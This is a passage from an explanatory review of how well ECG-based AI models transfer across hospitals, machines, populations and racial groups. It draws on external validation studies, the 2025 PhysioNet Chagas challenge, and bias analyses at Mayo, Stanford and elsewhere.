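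These experiments show that a classifier can learn a device shortcut from ordinary hospital data. They do not show how many published ECG models have done so, because Mussabayeva and colleagues fitted the classifiers themselves. The researchers also found that how easily the device can be identified poorly predicts performance elsewhere. On PTB-XL, the network whose output contained the least information about the device transferred worst.

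### The Mayo Clinic model in Russia

Researchers at the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota trained one of the best-known ECG models for LVSD on data from 44,959 patients and reported an AUROC of 0.93 in a separate group of Mayo patients. *External validation of a deep learning electrocardiogram algorithm to detect ventricular dysfunction* (Attia, Tseng and colleagues, 2021) tested the model, without retraining, on 4,277 adults from a population study in the Russian cities of Arkhangelsk and Novosibirsk. The AUROC was 0.82 (95% confidence interval 0.75 to 0.90).

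At the original cut-off of 0.256, however, the model detected only 7 of the 26 participants with LVSD in Russia (26.9%), compared with 86.3% at Mayo. Specificity was higher in Russia (97.4% compared with 85.7%). Lowering the cut-off to 0.0163 raised the number of detected cases to 22, but the model then flagged 36% of all participants, and only 1.4% of those flagged had LVSD. Attia and colleagues concluded that different populations may need different cut-offs, partly because LVSD was much rarer in Russia (0.6%) than at Mayo (7.8%).

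However, prevalence alone cannot explain the large changes in sensitivity and specificity, which mean that the network gave lower outputs to people with LVSD as well as to people without it. The Russian participants were younger and healthier than Mayo's patients, which explains the lower outputs for people without LVSD. Possible reasons for the lower outputs in people with LVSD include milder disease and the Hungarian-made ECG machines, which filtered the signal differently.

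Errors in the echocardiograms could also have contributed to the decline. If the scans had wrongly shown LVSD in 0.3% of participants, about 13 of the 26 people counted as cases would not have had it. Attia and colleagues varied the measurement of ejection fraction and saw no significant effect on the results, but they could not tell whether the decline came from the ECG processing or the echocardiograms.

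### One network trained at four hospitals

Comparing two published models does not show whether a difference in performance comes from the training data or the network's design. In *Importance of external validation and subgroup analysis of artificial intelligence*, Yagi, Goto and colleagues (2022) trained the same network separately at Brigham and Women's Hospital (BWH) and Massachusetts General Hospital (MGH) in Boston, the University of California San Francisco (UCSF), and Keio University Hospital in Japan, then tested each version at all four. The table gives the AUROCs for the BWH and Keio versions.

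| Test hospital | Trained at BWH | Trained at Keio |
|---|---|---|
| BWH | 0.913 | 0.856 |
| MGH | 0.905 | 0.849 |
| UCSF | 0.910 | 0.877 |
| Keio | 0.915 | 0.914 |

The two versions were equally accurate at the hospitals that trained them, but only the BWH version kept its accuracy elsewhere. With cut-offs that detected 80% of cases at MGH, 41% of the patients flagged by the BWH version had a low ejection fraction, compared with 27% for the Keio version. Doctors would need about 2.4 echocardiograms to find each case with the BWH version and 3.7 with the Keio version.

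The BWH version did as well on the Japanese ECGs as the version trained there, so those ECGs cannot have been unusually hard to read. The Keio version must have learned something that worked mainly at Keio, or failed to learn something it needed elsewhere. It had fewer examples to learn from, as Keio contributed 30,836 ECGs and BWH 75,033. Yagi and colleagues could not identify the cause. They suspected the manufacturers' signal processing because all the versions had similar strengths and weaknesses across patient groups, but they had no hospital with several makes of machine in which to test this.

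The group put a model online, and another team tested it on 42,291 pairs of ECGs and echocardiograms from Leipzig, Germany (König, Hohenstein and colleagues, 2023, *Artificial intelligence-based identification of left ventricular systolic dysfunction from 12-lead electrocardiograms*). The ECG machines came from Spacelabs, an American manufacturer. The AUROC was 0.88. Removing baseline drift and extreme voltages made no difference in a random subset.

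The model ranked patients in Leipzig well, but its probabilities transferred less well. The sum of sensitivity and specificity was highest at a cut-off of 0.047. An output at such a cut-off is equally common among people with and without the disease, so a patient with that output has the same risk as the average patient. A well-calibrated model would therefore output the overall prevalence there, which was 14.9% in Leipzig. The model's outputs near the cut-off were about three times too low.

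### Simple and deep models

If networks fail because they depend on fine details of the signal, models that use a few standard measurements might transfer better. Hughes, Somani and colleagues (2024), in *Simple models vs. deep learning in detecting low ejection fraction*, tested this idea. They trained a neural network with 159,153 adjustable weights at Stanford, along with several much simpler models. One was a logistic regression with only five measurements:

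log(p / (1 − p)) = −9.10 + 0.00369T + 0.0203Q + 0.0197H − 0.000476S + 0.00673C

T is the height in microvolts of the T wave in lead aVR. The T wave appears as the ventricles recover after a beat. Q is the duration in milliseconds of the QRS complex, the sharp spike that appears as the ventricles activate. S is the lowest point in microvolts of the QRS complex in lead V3. H is the heart rate, and C is the interval from the start of the QRS complex to the end of the T wave, corrected for heart rate.

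The predicted risk is about 2.6% when T, Q, H, S and C are −250, 90, 70, −800 and 420, and about 30% when they are −50, 130, 90, −1,800 and 470. We can also use the formula to work out the effect of a different machine. If its software measured every QRS complex as 10 milliseconds longer, everyone's odds would rise by about 22%, but the ranking of patients would not change. Nobody can work out the effect of a new filter from the neural network's weights in this way.

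Hughes and colleagues tested the models at Columbia University's medical centre in New York and in UK Biobank. Stanford used Philips ECG software, while both test sites used General Electric systems.

| Model | Stanford | Columbia | UK Biobank |
|---|---|---|---|
| T wave in lead aVR alone | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Five measurements, logistic regression | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Five measurements, decision trees | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
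| Neural network | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.72–0.74 |

The network's AUROC in UK Biobank is 0.74 in the paper's text and 0.72 in a table. Both figures probably overstate its performance somewhat, because Hughes and colleagues tried eight ways of preparing the ECGs at each outside site and reported the network's best result.

They conclude that simpler models transfer better, but their evidence comes entirely from UK Biobank. At Columbia, the network and the logistic regression each lost 0.06, and the network remained clearly more accurate. In UK Biobank, only 96 of 34,280 participants had LVSD. The confidence interval there runs from 0.78 to 0.87 for the logistic regression and, in the table, from 0.67 to 0.78 for the network, so the difference is probably real but its size is uncertain.

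Hughes and colleagues think signal processing caused the network's poor result, although they inspected the recordings and found no difference. They argue that a difference in the participants would have harmed the simple models too, which makes sense if LVSD was harder for every model to detect in UK Biobank. But the network may also have learned signs of general ill health that accompany LVSD in hospital patients, which would be less useful among mostly healthy volunteers. The make of the ECG machine cannot be the whole explanation, because the network did much better on GE recordings at Columbia.

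Simple models can also be incompatible with other hospitals' data. At Stanford, a model using all 555 measurements from Philips software had an AUROC of 0.92, but Hughes and colleagues could not test it elsewhere because the other sites did not have all the measurements. *Web‐Based Application of Simplified Machine Learning for Detecting Reduced LVEF* describes a model that needs only age, sex and ten automatic measurements. Its AUROC was above 0.90 in internal tests, but its developers caution that the measurements come from one manufacturer.

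### The 2025 Chagas competition

The 2025 PhysioNet Challenge, an annual competition, tested how well ECG models work on data from unfamiliar sources. More than a hundred teams took part, and the task was to detect Chagas disease, a parasitic infection spread by insects, mainly in Central and South America. The disease can damage the heart years after infection, and the damage often shows on an ECG. A blood test can confirm the infection, but many affected areas can test only a small part of the population, so an ECG model could help decide whom to test.

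Reyna, Koscova and colleagues (2025) report in *Detection of Chagas Disease from the ECG* that the teams trained their models on three public collections, and the organisers tested them on three private ones that had never been online.

| Collection | Use | ECGs | Share with Chagas disease | Samples per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CODE-15%, Brazil | Training | 335,621 | 1.92% | 400 |
| SaMi-Trop, Brazil | Training | 1,631 | 100% | 400 |
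| PTB-XL, Germany | Training | 21,779 | 0% | 500 |
| REDS-II, Brazil | Validation | 1,419 | 54.85% | 300 |
| REDS-II, Brazil | Test | 560 | 50% | 300 |
| SaMi-Trop 3, Brazil | Test | 3,854 | 28.5% | 300 to 1,000 |
| ELSA-Brasil, Brazil | Test | 13,739 | 2.04% | 300 |

The labels varied in quality. Patients in CODE-15% reported for themselves whether they had the disease. Blood tests had confirmed the disease in all the SaMi-Trop patients, who already had heart damage. Nobody had tested the patients in PTB-XL, but the organisers assumed they were free of the disease because it does not normally spread in Germany.

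This mixture gave the networks at least two shortcuts. Anything typical of the German recordings, such as their sampling rate, indicated a negative example, but recognising these recordings would not have helped much because they made up only about 6% of the negative examples. Recognising SaMi-Trop recordings may have helped more, because that collection contained no negative examples and supplied about a fifth of the positive ones. Neither shortcut would help on the hidden data.

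The organisers adjusted all the hidden collections to a prevalence of about 2% to make them comparable. For REDS-II and SaMi-Trop 3, they included each negative ECG many times, with small changes in noise, filtering and sampling rate. This turned about 640 negative ECGs in the validation set into some 37,000. One uninfected person with a suspicious ECG could therefore appear nearly 60 times among a model's highest-ranked recordings, so the scores for these collections are less certain than the number of recordings suggests.

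The score was the share of all infected people who were among the 5% of patients with the highest predicted risk. Reyna and colleagues chose 5% as an estimate of how many people health services in Brazil could test. In a group of 1,000 people, 20 would have the disease and 50 could have a blood test. Choosing the 50 at random would find one infected person on average, for a score of 0.05. A model that found five would score 0.25.

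| Hidden collection | Median score | Winning team's score | Infected people found per 1,000, median |
|---|---|---|---|
| REDS-II, validation | 0.279 | 0.445 | 5.6 |
| REDS-II, test | 0.275 | 0.468 | 5.5 |
| SaMi-Trop 3 | 0.236 | 0.376 | 4.7 |
| ELSA-Brasil | 0.100 | 0.125 | 2.0 |

The prevalence was the same throughout, so it cannot explain the decline. New patients alone made little difference, as the two parts of REDS-II show. In SaMi-Trop 3, which had similar patients but different machines and collection methods, the median score was 15% lower than in the validation set. In ELSA-Brasil, which also had different machines and methods, it was 64% lower. Reyna and colleagues note that more of the infected people in ELSA-Brasil had no symptoms.

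This suggests that the kind of patient mattered more than the machine, though the comparison was not a controlled experiment. The confirmed cases in the training data all had heart damage. A network trained on them may have learned to recognise that damage, which many infected people have not developed. If so, part of the decline comes from a limit on what an ECG can show rather than a fault in the models.

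*Biomarker-Based Pretraining for Chagas Disease Screening in Electrocardiograms* (Stenhede and Ranjbar, 2026) describes the model that came fifth. The team did not use the German ECGs and resampled all recordings to the same rate. The model's score still fell from 0.439 in cross-validation on the training data to 0.412 on the hidden validation set and 0.269 on the hidden test data. The German shortcut therefore cannot explain this decline. Larger versions of the network scored higher in cross-validation but not on the hidden validation set, so relying on cross-validation would have led the team to choose the wrong model.

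Even in ELSA-Brasil, the collection most like a national screening programme, the median model found twice as many infected people as random selection, and the best model found more than two and a half times as many.

### Models that transferred well

The most independent evidence in favour of ECG models comes from the Netherlands. In 2026, Croon, Boonstra and colleagues identified 51 published models for detecting left ventricular systolic dysfunction (LVSD) and asked the developers to share them (*Artificial Intelligence-Enhanced Electrocardiogram Models for Detection of Left Ventricular Dysfunction*). Four groups from South Korea, the United States, Taiwan and the Netherlands did so. Croon and colleagues tested all four models on the same 1,203 Dutch patients, measuring ejection fraction with cardiac MRI.

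The models' AUROCs for detecting left ventricular systolic dysfunction (LVSD) ranged from 0.83 to 0.93, and from 0.87 to 0.96 in a subgroup with less complicated heart disease. The models were trained on very different populations, and most had not been trained on Dutch patients, so this is good evidence that a network can learn features of LVSD that do not depend on one hospital. But groups may be more willing to share models they are confident in, so the 47 models that were not shared could be worse.

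The largest recent American test used a commercial version of the Mayo Clinic model. *Multisite, External Validation of an AI-Enabled ECG Algorithm* (Carter, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) used records from 16,000 patients at four institutions in Massachusetts, New York, South Dakota and Utah, three with GE machines and one with Philips machines. Among the 13,960 patients whose ECGs the software accepted, the AUROC was 0.92. Sensitivity and specificity were above 80% at every site, and results did not detectably differ between manufacturers. Anumana, which sells the software, paid for the study but took no part in the data analysis. Mayo may profit from sales.

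The software rejected the other 2,040 ECGs, 1,719 of them because of the low-pass filter setting on the ECG machine. If each rejection counts as a wrong answer, sensitivity falls from 84.5% to 76.5% and specificity from 83.6% to 72.7%. This count is harsh because a doctor who gets no result can still order an echocardiogram. Still, the AUROC of 0.92 applies only to ECGs the software accepted.

Rejection rates also varied widely between hospitals. The software rejected about 32% of ECGs at Montefiore Medical Center in New York, which had the largest share of Black and Hispanic patients, and less than 1% at Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston, as calculated from the published numbers and the 4,000 records from each site. A model that was accurate in published tests could therefore be unable to process many of a hospital's ECGs until someone changed a setting.

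Rhee, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested a different commercial model in people who had paid for a health check in Korea. Their study, *Artificial Intelligence–Driven Electrocardiogram Screening for Asymptomatic Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction*, used 60,711 ECGs with matching echocardiograms. The developers had trained the model at four other Korean hospitals, and Rhee and colleagues did not change it or its cut-off. Only 32 of the echocardiograms showed LVSD. The model detected 29 of these cases and had an AUROC of 0.973.

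The model also raised 348 false alarms. In 291 of these, the patient had another notable heart finding, such as a previous heart attack or an irregular rhythm. The main uncertainty comes from the small number of cases, which gives a confidence interval for the AUROC of 0.912 to 0.999. The model's maker, Medical AI, funded the study and employed many of its authors.

Karabayir and Akbilgic, who develop ECG models, argue that such models generalise well. One of their examples is a model that predicts heart failure within ten years. Its AUROC was 0.76 in the American study that supplied the training data, 0.77 in a second study with a different ethnic mix, and 0.77 in hospital patients in Memphis. A conventional risk calculator developed in the first study, based on age, blood pressure, smoking and similar factors, scored 0.80, 0.76 and 0.71 in the same three groups.

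The Memphis ECGs came from a different company's information system, and Karabayir and Akbilgic take this as evidence that the model works across manufacturers. But these systems store and process ECGs from the recording machines, so a difference in systems does not show how much the machines differed.

*Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence-Based Electrocardiography for the Detection of Heart Diseases* combined five external validations of models for low ejection fraction, with 101,875 patients. The pooled sensitivity was 86%, the pooled specificity 79% and the summary AUROC 0.89. The five include Carter's and König's studies but not the Russian or UK Biobank results, so the pooled results come mainly from patients whose doctors had already ordered a heart scan.

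### Why some models transfer and others do not

The Russian and Korean results suggest that the move from hospital patients to the general population does not fully explain why models fail.

| | Russia | United States | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| People tested | General population | Patients in routine care | Health-check clients |
| Share with LVSD | 0.6% | 7.9% | 0.054% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
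| Sensitivity at the preset cut-off | 26.9% | 84.5% | 90.6% |
| Specificity | 97.4% | 83.6% | 99.4% |
| Positive predictive value | 5.9% | 30.5% | 7.7% |

LVSD was more than ten times rarer in the Korean study than in the Russian one, yet the Korean model worked well at its original cut-off. Milder disease does not easily explain the Russian result either. Half of the Korean cases had an ejection fraction of 37% or more, making them milder than any case that met the Russian definition of 35% or less. A healthy population can make discrimination easier, because fewer people have other heart problems that resemble LVSD on an ECG. The higher AUROCs in Croon and colleagues' less complicated patients fit this explanation.

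The equipment is therefore a plausible cause of the weaker results in Russia, and perhaps in UK Biobank. The American and Korean tests used machines from large manufacturers, and the American software rejected recordings in the wrong format. But the models differed too, and none of these studies recorded the same patients on two machines, which would show directly how much the equipment matters.

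The training data also affect how well a model works at other hospitals. Network design cannot explain the gap between the BWH and Keio versions, and a network trained on a larger or more varied dataset is less likely to rely on patterns specific to one hospital. This is one reason to build foundation models, which learn general features from a very large number of ECGs and then a particular task from a smaller set. *Artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiography for assessment of left ventricular systolic dysfunction* (Bollmann, Pradler and colleagues, 2026) reviews several of them.

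A network pretrained on 800,035 ECGs without diagnoses detected low ejection fraction in outside data with an AUROC of 0.949, compared with 0.894 for the same kind of network without pretraining. In another comparison, across 11 datasets, the advantage was smaller (0.926 versus 0.917), although it grew when there were fewer training examples. Varied training data is not essential, however, since the original Mayo model came from a single institution and its commercial successor did well at four others.

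The condition a model detects may matter as much as its training. A very weak heart often changes the ECG a great deal, while milder or more varied conditions change it less. Karabayir and Akbilgic describe a network that detected three forms of heart failure at once. For an ejection fraction below 40%, its AUROC rose from 0.90 in North Carolina to 0.92 in Memphis. It fell from 0.81 to 0.76 for an ejection fraction between 40% and 50%, and from 0.80 to 0.73 for heart failure with a normal ejection fraction. The patients, hospitals and information systems were the same for all three, so the differences must have come from the conditions. The poor scores for Chagas disease in people without symptoms fit this pattern.

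Other diseases can also make the signal harder to detect. At BWH, the version trained there had an AUROC of 0.913 overall, but 0.856 in patients with atrial fibrillation and 0.791 in those with left bundle branch block, a fault in the heart's electrical conduction that widens the QRS complex. A hospital with many such patients would see a lower overall AUROC even if the network worked as well in each group as it did at BWH. These patients are likely to have an echocardiogram anyway, so the lower AUROC in these groups may matter less for screening.

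A model can rank patients well in a new setting and still miss many cases at its preset cut-off, so the cut-off may need to change. *Validating ECG-Based Artificial Intelligence Models for Cardiomyopathy Detection in Obstetric Patients* tested two models on the same 1,763 patients from several countries. Their AUROCs were 0.865 and 0.925, but at the preset cut-offs they detected 46% and 64% of patients with a low ejection fraction.

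## Do ECG models fail across racial and ethnic groups?

Even a single hospital may use an ECG model on patients from different racial and ethnic groups, and healthy people's ECGs differ slightly between these groups on average. *A Review of Racial Differences and Disparities in ECG* (Zheng, Ani and colleagues, 2025) reports that the QRS complex tends to be taller in Black people than in White people. Healthy Black adults are also more likely to have T waves that point down instead of up, and to have early repolarisation, a raised section just after the QRS complex that is usually harmless but can resemble a heart attack. The QT interval, which runs from the start of the QRS complex to the end of the T wave, tends to be shorter in African American and Asian people than in White people.

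Such differences can cause a rule with a fixed limit to give wrong results. The old 35-millimetre rule for a thickened left ventricle will flag more healthy people in a group with taller waves. *Beyond Racial Categorization in Sports Cardiology*, a review of studies of athletes, gives an example from professional soccer in which abnormal ECGs were about twice as common in Black players as in White players (13.0% compared with 6.4%), but thorough heart examinations found no disease.

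The differences are not consistent, however. Another review, *The Impact of Ethnicity on Athlete ECG Interpretation*, counted 26 papers that found differences between Black and White athletes and six that found none. In one study of soccer players, tall waves were less common in Black players. Some differences are also tiny. *Electrocardiographic Findings in Brazilian Adults without Heart Disease* gives a typical PR interval (the time the signal takes to reach the ventricles) of 164 milliseconds in White men and 166 in Black men. Among White men alone, the interval ranged from 118 to 216 milliseconds.

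### Predicting race from an ECG

Many small ECG differences between groups can still add up to a recognisable pattern. In *Assessing and Mitigating Bias in Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Noseworthy, Attia and colleagues (2020) trained a network to sort Mayo Clinic patients into five racial and ethnic groups by their ECGs. Its AUROC was 0.84 for recognising Black patients and 0.76 for White patients.

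Mass General Brigham's *Research Spotlight* describes a later experiment at the Massachusetts hospital group. Researchers started with about 10 million ECGs and kept only those of people without heart or brain disease. Their best network correctly classified people as self-identified Black or White more than 86% of the time, relying heavily on the QRS complex.

The patterns the network used looked similar in Black and White newborns and diverged with age. The network also misclassified White people as Black more often if they had low incomes. The researchers think social and environmental factors may be responsible. The income result supports this, but the age pattern is weaker evidence because genetic effects can also take years to appear. Genes do influence the ECG. *Deep representation learning of electrocardiogram reveals biological insights in cardiac phenotypes* links its shape to 170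 places in the genome, although this does not mean genes explain the differences between groups.

Differences between ECG machines could also explain some of the 86%. The recordings span five decades and several hospitals, so if Black and White patients tended to attend different hospitals or came in different periods, the network could have distinguished them partly by the equipment used.

### Why a different ECG need not mean a worse prediction

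Whether a group difference harms a disease model depends on how it changes the model's scores. Suppose scores average 0 in people without the disease and 2 in people with it, with a standard deviation of 1 in both, and doctors use a cut-off of 1. The table shows what happens in three groups.

| Group | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original population | 0.92 | 84% | 84% |
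| Everyone scores 0.5 higher | 0.92 | 93% | 69% |
| A harmless pattern makes 10% of healthy people score like patients | 0.88 | 84% | 77% |

If the model ignores the features that differ, nothing changes. If the difference raises everyone's score equally, the AUROC within the group stays the same, but the number of false alarms nearly doubles. The AUROC falls only if the difference makes sick and healthy people harder to tell apart, as when a harmless T-wave pattern looks like disease. A study that reports only the AUROC for each group would therefore miss the increase in false alarms.

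Even if a network can recognise race from an ECG, a disease model may not use that information. In experiments by Mussabayeva and colleagues, how easily a network could identify the ECG machine was a poor predictor of how well it transferred.

Using race could even improve a network's predictions in the hospital that supplied the training data. *Evaluating the Performance and Potential Bias of Predictive Models* describes a group of heart-failure patients in which 19% of Black patients had a form of cardiac amyloidosis, a build-up of abnormal protein in the heart, compared with 3% to 5% of patients in other groups. A network could learn to predict a higher risk for Black patients, but this adjustment would be wrong at a hospital where the disease was equally common in all groups.

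### Similar accuracy for a weak heart

The Mayo Clinic model for LVSD was trained on patients who were 96.2% non-Hispanic White. Noseworthy and colleagues tested it on 52,870 other Mayo patients.

| Group | Patients | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Non-Hispanic White | 44,524 | 0.931 |
| Black | 651 | 0.937 |
| Asian | 557 | 0.961 |
| Hispanic | 331 | 0.937 |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 223 | 0.938 |

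They also trained a network using only the non-Hispanic White patients in the original data. Its AUROC was at least 0.930 in every group.

The smaller groups have too few patients to rule out moderate differences in performance. If about 8% of the American Indian patients had LVSD, as in the Mayo data overall, there were only about 17 cases, and the AUROC could be off by roughly 0.08 in either direction. But a drop in performance as large as that of many polygenic scores would probably have been visible in at least one of the four groups.

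The same model's AUROC fell to 0.82 in Russia, where most participants were presumably of European descent and the ECGs were recorded with different equipment. It did better in Black and Asian patients at Mayo, so the setting seems to have mattered more than race for this model.

### Young Black patients at Stanford

The clearest evidence of a failure comes from Kaur, Hughes and colleagues (2023), in *Race, Sex and Age Disparities in the Performance of ECG Deep Learning*. They used ECGs from 290,252 Stanford patients, 4% of them Black, to train and test a network that predicts who will develop heart failure within five years. Its overall AUROC was between 0.77 and 0.79 in White, Black, Hispanic and Asian patients, but a gap appeared when they also divided the patients by age.

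| Patients aged 40 or under | AUROC | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.69 | 0.64–0.75 |
| Non-Hispanic White | 0.80 | 0.78–0.81 |
| Hispanic | 0.81 | 0.79–0.83 |
| Asian | 0.82 | 0.79–0.85 |

The racial gap was widest among women. The AUROC for young Black women was also 0.69, with an interval of 0.62 to 0.77, and was not significantly different from that for young Black men. The AUROC varied even more by age than by race, falling from 0.80 in the youngest patients to 0.66 in those over 80.

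The model also tended to underestimate risk in Black patients, especially women. The paper describes the predictions for Black men as too low in its results section but too high in its discussion.

Kaur and colleagues suspect that the gap comes from harmless ECG patterns that are common in healthy Black women but rare in the mostly White training data. The gap remained when they trained the network on equal numbers from each group and when they trained a separate network for each group, which suggests that a shortage of Black patients was not the only problem. But both approaches left much less training data, which may have cancelled out any benefit. Adding race, age and sex as inputs narrowed the gap, partly because predictions got worse for the other groups. Lowering the cut-off from 0.20 to 0.15 for young Black women raised sensitivity by 21 percentage points, but changing the cut-off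 cannot improve how the model ranks patients.

Missed diagnoses could also explain some of the gap, but they are unlikely to explain all of it. The outcome was a recorded diagnosis, and Kaur and colleagues note that doctors may miss heart failure more often in Black patients and in women. If the model correctly ranked a patient with undiagnosed heart failure as high-risk, that would count as an error. Suppose the true AUROC was 0.80, 8.7% of patients had a recorded diagnosis, and doctors missed an equal number of similar cases. The missed cases would make up about 9.5% of the patients counted as healthy. The measured AUROC would then be 0.905 × 0.80 + 0.095 × 0.50, or about 0.77, which is still well above 0.69.

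The Stanford and Mayo results are compatible. Both models had similar AUROCs across racial groups when each group was taken as a whole, and Mayo's 651 Black patients probably included too few young people with LVSD to reveal a gap like Stanford's. The tasks also differ, since the Mayo model detects existing heart weakness that a scan can confirm, while the Stanford model predicts a future illness with many causes.

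### Weak evidence of bias

Other often cited examples of bias are less convincing. In *Postdevelopment Performance and Validation of the Artificial Intelligence-Enhanced Electrocardiogram*, Harmon, Mangold and colleagues (2023) tested a Mayo model for cardiac amyloidosis on 440 patients with the disease and 6,600 without it. The AUROC was 0.84 overall and at least 0.81 in White patients, Black patients and patients of other races, but only 0.66 in Hispanic patients.

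The Hispanic figure is based on only eight people with the disease. Its confidence interval runs from 0.42, which is worse than guessing, to 0.90, which is better than the overall result. Making the interval four times narrower would take about 16 times as many cases. Mayo found the eight over about two and a half years, so at that rate it would need about 40 years to find 128.

Even a real gap might not come from ethnicity itself. The model's AUROC was only 0.75 in patients whose ECG showed a thickened left ventricle, which high blood pressure can cause. A group in which high blood pressure is more common could therefore have a lower AUROC even if the model worked equally well in similar patients from every group.

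*Artificial intelligence bias in the prediction and detection of cardiovascular disease* (Mihan, Pandey and Van Spall, 2024) lists an ECG model for faulty heart valves as an example of bias. Its evidence is a "prevalence detected" of 4.4% in Black patients and 10% in White patients. Valve disease may just have been less common in the Black patients, so these figures do not show that the model was less accurate for them.

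Models for other conditions could still be worse than those for LVSD. *Mapping Algorithmic Bias in AI-Powered Electrocardiogram Interpretation Across the AI Life Cycle*, a 2026 plan for a review, cites work in which tools trained mainly on White men were worse at detecting heart attacks in women and people of African descent.

### Training on one group and testing on the others

In *Artificial intelligence electrocardiography for left ventricular systolic dysfunction demonstrates preserved performance*, Hsieh, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) changed the racial make-up of the training data while keeping its size the same. They began with a foundation model pretrained on 983,200 ECGs. Pretraining divided each ten-second recording into 600 pieces, hid three-quarters of them and taught the network to reconstruct the hidden pieces, a task that requires no diagnoses.

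They then fine-tuned the network to detect LVSD, training it further on ECGs from patients whose LVSD status was known. The ECGs came from a set of 44,815 patients at three American health systems, in California, Texas and the Midwest. They trained one version only on White patients, another only on non-White patients, and a third on an almost even mixture of the two. They tested all three on the same patients, and the table gives the AUROCs.

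| Test group | Patients | White-only training | Non-White training | Mixed training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 4,440 | 0.907 | 0.907 | 0.910 |
| Black | 558 | 0.925 | 0.908 | 0.916 |
| Asian | 925 | 0.907 | 0.900 | 0.925 |
| Other | 3,040 | 0.912 | 0.911 | 0.911 |

Every version had an AUROC of at least 0.90 in every group, and the White-only version had the highest AUROC in Black patients. Sensitivity was between 82% and 88% in all twelve combinations, and specificity between 81% and 87%. When the White-only version flagged a Black patient, it was right 55% of the time, compared with 38% for a White patient. This is mostly because LVSD was more common in the Black patients. The published figures imply that about 17% had it, compared with 11% of the White patients.

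The small differences in the table probably mean little. There were only about 94 cases among the Black patients, so by a standard formula the uncertainty in their AUROC is about ±0.04, more than twice what the paper reports. Hsieh and colleagues also compared versions of the model by sex, and the one trained on both sexes scored about 0.88. The version trained on a racially mixed group scored 0.91 on a test set of the same size from the same data. The paper does not explain this gap, which is larger than any effect of racial make-up in the table.

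Networks trained only on women had lower AUROCs than networks trained only on men, even when tested on women (0.864 compared with 0.882). This may be because fewer women had LVSD, which left fewer examples of the disease to train on. The number of sick patients in the training data may matter more than how closely they resemble the people doctors will test.

Hsieh and colleagues suggest that the signs of LVSD may be the same in every group and that regulators could reconsider strict demands for demographic balance. Their experiment supports only the narrower conclusion that the ECGs with diagnoses can come from one racial group. The pretraining collections included recordings from Brazil, China, Europe and the United States, so even the White-only version had already learned the general features of ECGs from many populations. Training a network without pretraining would have shown how much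 those varied recordings contributed.

The Mayo network trained only on White patients partly fills this gap, although its test groups were small. In both studies, however, the training and test patients attended the same health systems. White and Black patients in Texas share hospitals, doctors and ECG machines, so they are not separate populations in the way that patients in Texas and participants in a Finnish or Japanese study would be.

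When Hsieh and colleagues tested their models on patients at Columbia University's medical centre in New York, the AUROCs ranged from 0.822 to 0.917 across racial groups and training sets. At Columbia, up to a year could pass between a patient's ECG and scan, compared with 30 days in the original data, so some patients' hearts may have changed between the two tests. Several team members work for Carelog, a California company.

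Hsieh and colleagues also warn that similar AUROCs do not guarantee similar calibration or error rates. Patients can be disadvantaged even before a model makes a prediction. For example, the software that Carter and colleagues tested rejected many ECGs at the hospital with the most Black and Hispanic patients.

### Tests in Kenya, India and elsewhere

In the most demanding recent test, a model from South Korea performed well on patients in Kenya. UT Southwestern's *AI-powered electrocardiogram detects early signs of heart failure* (2026) describes a study of nearly 6,000 patients at eight Kenyan clinics, 1,444 of whom also had an echocardiogram. The model detected 95.6% of the patients with left ventricular systolic dysfunction and correctly cleared 79.4% of those without it. Its AUROC was 0.96, compared with 0.919 in an earlier test at a Korean hospital, reported by Lee, Jang and colleagues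 (2025) in *Transparent and Robust Artificial Intelligence-Driven Electrocardiogram Model for Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction*.

The patients in Kenya differed in more than ancestry, so the higher figure there does not mean that the model works better. The Kenyan researchers chose people for echocardiograms partly by their risk of heart disease, and 14.1% had LVSD. About 43% of positive results were correct, but that figure would fall to about 13% at an ordinary clinic if only 3% of patients had LVSD. A single company, Tricog Health, recorded the ECGs and scans, so the results may not apply to the machines clinics already own. The model's maker supplied the software, and the lead researcher has received fees from both companies. Still, with an AUROC of 0.96, the model is unlikely to have lost much performance because of ancestry.

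In the latest Indian study, *AI-augmented ECG for pre-echocardiography triage*, Kumara Swamy, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained a model in Bengaluru to detect any of several problems, including a low ejection fraction and faulty valves. Its AUROC was 0.87 there and 0.84 in 20,053 patients in Kolkata. Both hospitals belong to the same group, and the Kolkata test left out patients with pacemakers. The study shows that an Indian model can work in another Indian city, but it doesn't show whether models from other countries would work in India.

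There is also some evidence for conditions other than LVSD. *External assessment of an artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiogram for aortic stenosis detection* reports that a Mayo model for detecting a narrowed heart valve, developed in a mostly White population, had an AUROC of 0.85 in Asian patients, close to its original result. Researchers have also tested a single-lead model for predicting heart failure on participants in ELSA-Brasil. Across American, British and Brazilian cohorts, people with a positive result had three to seven times the risk of people with a negative result. This shows that the model helps predict heart failure in Brazil, but not that it is as accurate there as elsewhere.

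### Why ancestry affects polygenic scores more directly

A polygenic score is calculated from genetic markers that stand in for the causes of a disease. Because genotypes differ with ancestry, these markers can fail in another population even if the biology of the disease is identical. An ECG model instead uses the heart's electrical activity, which a weak heart alters in similar ways in people of different ancestries. Genes influence the recording too, but so do age, body build, blood pressure and medication.

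An ECG model can rely on shortcuts, such as patterns specific to one machine, but these depend more on how a hospital uses its equipment than on a patient's ancestry. This would explain why ECG models can lose accuracy when moved to another hospital, yet perform about equally well across racial groups within the same hospital.

The results fit this explanation. Polygenic scores for atrial fibrillation predicted less well in people of African ancestry than in Europeans, whereas the Mayo model detected LVSD about equally well in Black and White patients. But these are different diseases, and LVSD leaves unusually strong signs on an ECG. The Stanford results suggest that a model that predicts future heart failure may depend more on subtle features that vary between groups.

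The comparison is also weak because the ECG studies mostly use race as patients report it or hospitals record it, while geneticists have measured how the accuracy of polygenic scores falls with genetic distance. "Asian" in an American hospital can mean Indian, Chinese or Filipino, and most African Americans have some European ancestry. The ECG models' accuracy could therefore fall with genetic distance within these broad groups even if AUROCs are similar across them. Most countries have no published test of these models.

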